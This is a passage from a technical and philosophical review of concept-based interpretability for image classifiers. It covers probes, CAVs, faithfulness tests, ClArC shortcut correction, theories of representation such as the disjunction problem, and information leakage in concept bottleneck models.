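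Their second experiment, on the ISIC 2019 skin pictures, gives a realistic case of a concept that can be read from a network but that the network seems not to use. They trained ten VGG-16 networks, inserting the dark outline of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. Across these networks, ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%, and the accuracy due to the lens rose from 0 to 7.0 percentage points. They then tested the network trained without the lens on new sets of pictures in which the lens appeared with melanoma increasingly often. ICON's share for the lens in the last two layers was below 1% on every set, while the linear probe's share reached 12% and the scores of two kinds of CAV stayed high.

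If nearly all pictures with a lens show melanoma, a network that recognises melanoma by the lesion alone will still have different activations for pictures with and without a lens. A probe can use that difference to detect the lens in these pictures, even though the network doesn't use the lens to recognise melanoma.

Rane and colleagues take the correct value to be zero because the lens never appeared in the network's training data. This is plausible but not certain, since a network can react to a new object that resembles something it was trained on, such as the dark corners of other skin pictures. Rane and colleagues inserted the lens themselves, so comparing the network's outputs for the same pictures with and without it could test this assumption.

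They also applied ICON to two networks that read brain scans. One distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe ranked sex, body mass index and several other concepts highly, while ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of the original network's small advantage over guessing had depended on sex.

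The other network estimated people's age, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to all the other named concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status second only to age. For six of the eight concepts that either method ranked highest after age, Rane and colleagues could build test sets in which the concept was no longer correlated with age. The error never changed by more than 0.07 years on average, which is good evidence that the network didn't use these concepts as substitutes for age. Employment status was not among the six, because the youngest groups contained no retired people. A second test checked whether the network depended on a concept once age and the other seven concepts were known. It found no significant effect of employment status, but it found small effects for the three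 concepts that ICON ranked highest after age.

### Whether discovered concepts reproduce the output

Methods such as ACE and CRAFT present a class as a few directions, each with an importance score. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) tests whether one can recover the network's output from these scores. The usual test is to delete the most important concepts and measure how much the network's performance drops. Kumar and Ahuja object that setting a concept to zero may not remove it, or may affect other concepts too. They add that the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, in which case its output means little. The same objection applies to switching off units, though it is less serious for a unit that is already at zero on most pictures.

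Their alternative is a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the network's score for a class from the explanation alone. It multiplies the response of each direction by its importance and adds up the products:

predicted score for class i = αᵢ₁pᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂pᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖpᵢₖ,

where the p's are the responses to the picture and the α's are the importance scores. If two directions respond with 4 and 2 and have importances of 0.5 and 1.5, the predicted score is 5. The formula applies only to the last layer before the class scores, which in these networks is itself linear, so a perfect explanation is always possible.

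Kumar and Ahuja use two error measures that cover all the classes. One is the average absolute error of the scores. For the other, the probability error, they convert the scores to probabilities and take half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

To check the measure, they tested it on a perfect explanation, one with random importances, and one with both random importances and random directions. The network was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the classes of Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. With their formula, the probability errors were 0, 0.862 and 0.883, in that order. An older measure, which reconstructs the activations and runs the network's last layer on them, gave 0, 0 and 0.882 because it does not use the importance scores. Another measure trains a small network with about a million weights to do the reconstruction. In one version,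 its error was 0.865 for the perfect explanation but only 0.125 for the completely random one, so the low error evidently came from the extra network rather than the concepts.

They then compared seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Average score error | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
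| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Random directions and importances | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. By the two error measures, CRAFT does about as well as random numbers. But it finds the network's top class for 90.6% of the pictures, which random numbers almost never do, so its directions do carry information about the classes. The errors may be large partly because the predicted scores are on the wrong scale. If every predicted score were a quarter of the true one, the classes would be in the right order, yet both errors could be large. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because the order of the other classes was also poor. The rank correlation between predicted and true scores was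 0.07 for CRAFT and 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder.

They suggest that most methods do badly because they learn each class's directions only from pictures of that class, and these directions describe other pictures poorly. Finding more concepts helped consistently only for MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept with several directions together.

Whether this criticism counts against a method depends on how its importance scores are used. Someone who uses them to rank concepts for one class doesn't need them to predict the scores of a hundred other classes. The criticism is stronger when the importance scores are meant to explain the network's decision, because that decision depends on how the classes compare.

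A good result on this test would also not show that the network uses the labeled concept. If two units always have the same activation and the network uses only the first, an explanation based on the second still predicts every score correctly. The formula also doesn't include the concept names, so swapping "wheel" and "road" would leave the errors unchanged.

### Correcting a model with its CAV

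If a direction carries a concept that the network relies on, suppressing that direction should change the network's behaviour predictably. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested two methods that use a CAV to stop a network from relying on a misleading feature.

P-ClArC replaces one layer's activations a with a − (v·a − v·z)v, where v is the CAV and z is the average activation of pictures without the feature. With the earlier "lamp" CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and z = (5, 4), a picture with activations (8, 8) moves to (5, 4). All pictures then have the same response along the CAV, so later layers can't use that response to tell them apart. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on the square of its output's derivative along the CAV, the same derivative whose sign TCAV counts.

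Delzer and Bender trained ResNet-18 networks on small image collections in which a misleading feature almost always appeared with one class. For example, they added watermarks to photographs of faces and made the watermarks more opaque on nearly all the smiling faces. In most collections, the rarest combination of class and feature had only eight training images and two validation images. They report the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and feature, so a network that relied only on the misleading feature would score about 50%.

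In the table, "both classes" means that the feature is unevenly distributed in both classes, and "one class" means that it is unevenly distributed in one class and evenly split in the other.

| Task (misleading feature) | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, both classes | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark), one class | 59.4% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
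| Blond hair (gender), both classes | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colours), both classes | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colours), one class | 75.4% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of follicles (size) | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

P-ClArC improved the network in all nine tests and RR-ClArC in eight. The gains were small for gender, which is a much more complex feature than background brightness. CFKD, the most consistent method, doesn't use a CAV. It generates edited pictures that change the network's answer, has a teacher judge whether the true class has changed too, and adds the pictures whose class is unchanged to the training set. The comparison is not quite even, because the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert.

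The improvements are evidence that the CAVs contained something the networks relied on. They don't measure how much the networks relied on it, since Delzer and Bender also retrained the layers after the P-ClArC step and chose the settings that gave the best average accuracy on the validation pictures. Repeating the procedure with a random direction would show how much of the gain comes from the CAV.

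Eight pictures are also very few for estimating a direction, and two validation pictures are too few for choosing the settings, because the accuracy for a group can then only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The follicle collection had more pictures in its rarest group, but validation accuracy was a poor guide there too. Delzer and Bender chose a P-ClArC version with an SVM direction, which scored 76.6% on the test pictures, while a difference of means with otherwise identical settings would have scored 81.1%. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings, and small changes could alter its accuracy drastically.

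Both methods require labels showing which pictures contain the misleading feature. When Delzer and Bender estimated these labels by grouping saliency maps instead of using the true ones, they got usable labels for only five of the nine collections. On the follicles, RR-ClArC then scored 68.8%, worse than the uncorrected network, while P-ClArC scored 78.3%, higher than its score with the true labels. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the unreliable choice of settings.

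## What it takes for a unit or direction to mean a concept

Suppose a unit fires on nearly all horses and little else, and the network's answers depend on it. Someone who concludes that the unit means "horse" is relying on an argument like this:

1. The unit covaries with the horses that people have labelled.
2. A unit that covaries with horses carries information about horses.
3. If a unit carries information about horses and the network uses it for that information, the unit represents horses.
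4. So the unit means "horse".

Researchers can measure whether a unit or direction covaries with a concept, though the result holds only for pictures like the ones they used. The other steps need arguments about what information and representation are.

### Carrying information

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses the standard definition of mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the entropy of X, or its average surprise, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is a fire.

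On this definition, the unit carries information about horses, but also about many other things. Suppose 10% of the pictures show a horse, 40% show grass, and every horse stands on grass. A unit that fires on exactly the pictures with horses carries 0.47 bits of information about horses and 0.14 bits about grass. The definition is also symmetrical, so horses carry as much information about the unit as the unit does about horses. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though no system has to use it, so covariation alone is not representation.

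Someone who thinks meaning is correlation could answer that a unit means whatever it correlates with best. Network Dissection similarly picks the concept with the highest IoU. Choosing the best correlate rules out "grass", but it also means the unit can never be mistaken. If the unit fires on cows as well as horses, it correlates best with "horse or cow", so firing on a cow is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers consider the possibility of error essential to representation. When someone glimpses crumpled paper in the wind and mistakes it for a cat, the thought is wrong because it represents a cat and the paper isn't one.

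One reply is to count only correlations under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* objects that a state that only dogs cause under normal conditions might mean "dog under normal conditions" instead of "dog". For a network, normal conditions would presumably be pictures like those in its training data. In those pictures, the concept may always appear with the same other things.

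### Horses on grass

Suppose that every available picture of a horse shows a brown horse on grass, that no picture shows another large brown animal outdoors, and that a unit fires on exactly the pictures with horses. The labels "horse", "horse on grass" and "large brown animal outdoors" then all have perfect precision and recall, and any other score that compares activations with the presence of a concept is also the same for all three. Switching off the unit doesn't distinguish the labels either, because the network loses the same information whichever label we use.

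New pictures can distinguish the labels, since they make different predictions about whether the unit will fire:

| New picture | "horse" | "horse on grass" | "large brown animal outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown horse on sand | yes | no | yes |
| White horse on grass | yes | yes | no |
| Brown cow on grass | no | no | yes |
| Brown horse in a stable | yes | no | no |

If the unit fires on the brown horse on sand, "horse on grass" is a poor description of what activates it. "Large brown animal outdoors" still fits, and so does "horse on grass or sand". Testing the unit on the white horse and the cow would narrow the choice further. Directions have the same problem, as the false-positive CAVs showed.

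Two labels can differ in meaning yet make the same prediction for every possible picture. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch. When a speaker says something on seeing a rabbit, the linguist might translate it as "There's a rabbit" or as "There are undetached rabbit parts". Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts, so pointing at more rabbits can't rule out either translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that Quine claims several translations can be equally correct, not that the linguist has too little evidence.

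The choice between "horse" and "horse on grass" as a unit's label depends on evidence that someone can collect. Quine's problem of indeterminate translation would instead arise for "horse" and "undetached horse parts", since no picture shows one without the other. Those two labels predict the same responses, so the choice between them matters little to someone who wants to predict how the unit responds. The comparison with translation is also loose, because Quine was writing about whole languages, where changing the translation of one word can make up for changing that of another, while a unit has only its activation.

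Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem is more troublesome for concept labels. Suppose a mental state normally occurs when someone sees a dog, but a fox in poor light also causes it. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the person mistook the fox for a dog. But if a state means whatever causes it, it could just as well mean "dog or fox", and then the person made no mistake.

Suppose we know a unit's response to every possible picture, and it fires on horses and some brown cows. It could mean "horse", in which case its responses to the cows are mistakes, or "horse or brown cow", in which case they are correct. If it doesn't fire on a horse on sand, it may have missed a horse, or it may mean "horse on grass" and be correct not to fire. Knowing every response doesn't tell us which ones are mistakes. The same question comes up whenever someone calls a unit polysemantic instead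 of saying that it detects one concept badly.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state acquires the function of indicating dogs during training, so later responses to foxes are errors. Fodor objected that a fox shown just before training ended would also have caused the state, so the learner could equally have learned "dog or fox". Saying that the teacher meant "dog" would explain the state's meaning by the teacher's intentions, which already have meaning.

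In an image classifier, the class labels determine which outputs are correct. A high score for "horse" on a picture labelled "cow" is an error. But nobody labels the hidden units. If every horse in the training pictures is on grass, a unit that responds to horses and one that responds only to horses on grass lead to the same answers, so fitting the labels doesn't favour either.

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause the state only because dogs do, so foxes would stop causing it if dogs did, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped. For the horse unit, this would mean that cows activate it only because horses do. An objection especially relevant to image models is that dogs cause the state only through how they look, so the state seems to depend more fundamentally on a doggish appearance than on dogs. A network receives only pixels, so by this test the unit would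 mean "horse-like appearance".

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan writes that no available account based on information or biological function can pick out such fine-grained meanings. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga agrees that existing accounts fail but proposes a new version of the account based on biological function.

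### Use and the possibility of error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for deciding whether part of a language model represents a property. Applied to an image model and horses, they are:

- Information: the activations carry information about whether a picture shows a horse.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
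- Misrepresentation: it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent whether a picture shows a horse.

To test for information, Harding trains a probe and checks that it works on new inputs. The lower the probe's error, the more information the activations must contain. The test for use is to change the activations so that they carry less information about the property, leave everything else about them unchanged, and check whether the network's performance gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so the change has to make the predictions of every plausible probe less certain. A probe is plausible if it resembles what the later layers could do, for example because it is linear and small.

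It is difficult to intervene on one property and leave everything else unchanged, because the same activations carry information about many properties. Harding gives the example of a language model filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". Its activations may carry information about which nouns are singular and about the structure of the sentence, and an intervention on one may damage the other. The problem is worse when all the horses in a set of pictures stand on grass. For those pictures, no intervention can remove the information about horses and keep the information about horses on grass, so the labels "horse" and "horse on grass" pass or fail together.

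On a correlational account, a representation can't be wrong. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it doesn't have, which usually makes the output worse. If a cow activates the horse unit and the network therefore answers "riding school", we can call the activation an error because the answer is wrong for the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case in a small network that compares inputs. Part of the network misrepresents two different inputs as the same, which helps explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

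The network's task can also narrow down what a unit represents. Suppose a network outputs "pasture" when the horse unit and a grass unit fire together, and "beach ride" when the horse unit and a sand unit fire together. The label "horse" fits both uses. If the unit meant "horse on grass" instead, the grass unit would be redundant and the combination with the sand unit would make no sense.

Yetman objects both to relying on a task and to requiring error. A map of Toronto helps to explain any journey through the city, so a representation should help to explain behaviour in more than one task. Success and failure also depend on how someone uses the map. A driver who reads a good map upside down gets lost. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways still works for a driver who stays on them. Yetman instead proposes four conditions: the state carries information about a feature,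 the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

These conditions avoid the conclusion that everything represents everything. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but nobody uses that information to navigate. The conditions don't solve the disjunction problem, because whether the unit enables robust behaviour related to horses or to horses and brown cows depends on how we describe the behaviour. The task at least provides an independent standard for what counts as a wrong answer. Harding doesn't claim to have solved the problem of meaning. She takes the task as given and calls the criteria building blocks, not necessary and sufficient conditions.

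### Coactivation and functional role

Freiesleben's account is about human concepts, which are those that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. On his account, part of a model represents a learned concept if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He means that the part represents the concept the way the variable m represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, not the way thoughts represent things.

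He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts but that the evidence that single units represent them is very weak. He cites the low IoU scores and experiments in which removing a unit reduced accuracy on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 "airplane" units from a ResNet would probably do little harm. This is a guess, and the ski-resort experiment counts against it. That experiment also supports his doubts about single units, because the drop in accuracy required removing a group of units.

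A unit that responds only to horses on grass could also seem to meet both conditions if every horse in the pictures is on grass. Freiesleben's notion of a functional role suggests that a network that has learned "horse" should also recognize horses in new surroundings, just as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen before. His definition also covers duplicate units, because it allows a combination of units to represent a concept.

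Even a unit that represents horses may not have the same meaning as the word "horse". Someone who understands the word knows that horses are animals, that people can ride them and that a foal is a young horse. A unit that only raises some class scores has few of these connections. Freiesleben cites Florian Boge's view that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which stand in for a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts.

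### Labels as predictions

Another option is to treat a label as a summary of past responses or a hypothesis about future ones, with no claim about meaning. Under the hypothesis "horse", the unit should fire on a horse on sand, which anyone can test. "Undetached horse parts" is the same hypothesis. Quine similarly judged translation by whether people could communicate smoothly, not by whether two expressions shared a meaning.

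Karen Neander's *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* criticises a comparable view of the mind, content pragmatism. It argues that the view, when pressed, threatens to collapse into one of the positions it was supposed to replace. These include naturalism, which explains the content of mental states in natural terms, and eliminativism, which denies that mental states have content. Someone who calls a unit's label useful but not true faces the same question, because it isn't clear why the label should be useful if nothing about the unit makes it correct.

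Eliminativism is easier to accept for units than for thoughts, though. It is hard to believe that people's thoughts are about nothing, but a network can work without any of its units meaning anything. A label is still correct if it predicts the unit's pattern of responses. But we can no longer say that a network misclassified a cow because a unit mistook it for a horse, only that the cow activated a unit that raises the score for "horse". This still explains the network's answer, which counts as wrong because it doesn't match the image's class label.

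### Units trained to match a label

Training units to have the right meanings might avoid the problem. Koh and colleagues tried this in 2020 with concept bottleneck models. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes such a model as an encoder, which predicts a value for each concept in a list (such as 0.95 for "mane" and 0.05 for "stripes"), and a classifier, which computes the class from these values alone. The training pictures have labels for both the concepts and the class.

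*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) credits Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) and Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with showing that these values can carry information beyond what the concepts mean, which is known as leakage. Suppose a model has to distinguish ponies from larger horses, all of which have manes, and its encoder gives "mane" a value of 0.9 for ponies and 0.8 for larger horses. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit is always right about the mane. The true label is "yes" for every animal, so it carries no information about the class, but the unit's value separates the two classes perfectly. If the classes are equally common, this is one bit of extra information. As *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out, the value is then no longer the probability that the animal has a mane.

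Extra information doesn't by itself change what a unit represents, just as information about ink doesn't change what a map of Toronto represents. It matters whether the classifier uses it, and this depends partly on the training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three procedures:

- Independent: the classifier learns from the true concept labels.
- Sequential: the encoder learns first, and the classifier then learns from its predicted values.
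- Joint: both parts learn at the same time, and the classifier uses the predicted values.

The classifier can learn that 0.9 means "pony" in the sequential and joint procedures, but not in the independent procedure, where it is trained only on the true labels.

Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would remove the leakage in this example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, but according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, such values still leak information, though less. An encoder can leak information through its errors. If it wrongly outputs 0 for "mane" on a few pictures, and nearly all of them show ponies, a 0 is evidence of a pony.

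Later work confirms that accurate concept predictions don't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit to help predict "male". The paper measures leakage by taking the concepts least correlated with the class and training one classifier on their true labels and another on the model's predicted values. If the second classifier does much better, the predicted values contain information about the class that the true labels lack.

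*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on two measures. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the class, compared with the concept's true value. Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. Both measures are zero when there is no leakage.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
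|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM (probabilistic) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM (energy-based) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from a single training run per design, so the small differences are uncertain. The higher value for CEM fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that richer concept representations tend to leak more. The result for ECBM is less encouraging than it looks, because this design predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept values may contain little leaked information because training does little to reward putting it there.

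Leakage is a problem for the argument about the horse unit because a unit can covary with one concept while the network uses it to recognise another. The "mane" unit covaries perfectly with manes and the classifier depends on it, but the classifier uses it to recognise ponies. To support a claim about what a unit means, a researcher has to show that the network uses the unit for its information about the concept. Showing that the unit carries this information and that the network uses the unit is not enough.

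### Concepts without a word

A network may also rely on patterns for which people have no word. Freiesleben cites 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that cause a classifier to fail. In a well-known case, noise too faint for people to see made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that some of the features behind such failures reliably predict the class in new, unaltered pictures, although people don't use them. Freiesleben gives the example of a fine texture typical of sweaters, which people may ignore because a sweater's shape is easier to recognise from a distance.

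This is good evidence that networks use information people ignore, but weaker evidence for non-human concepts. A texture that predicts sweaters in photographs may be a proxy in Boge's sense. Freiesleben also notes that the panda's shape should have outweighed any gibbon-like texture, so the network seems not to have learned how important each feature is. He still speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do. It is an open question whether people could come to understand the unused ones.

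TCAV can't find such concepts because it needs examples of them. Sparse autoencoders might, but a direction without a good label, like many of those that Meissen and colleagues found for faces, may be a mixture of unrelated patterns rather than a new concept. The evidence for a new concept would be more convincing if people could learn from examples to predict the direction's responses to new pictures. They could then name the pattern, and by Freiesleben's definition it would become a human concept, as "smartphone" did within the last hundred years.
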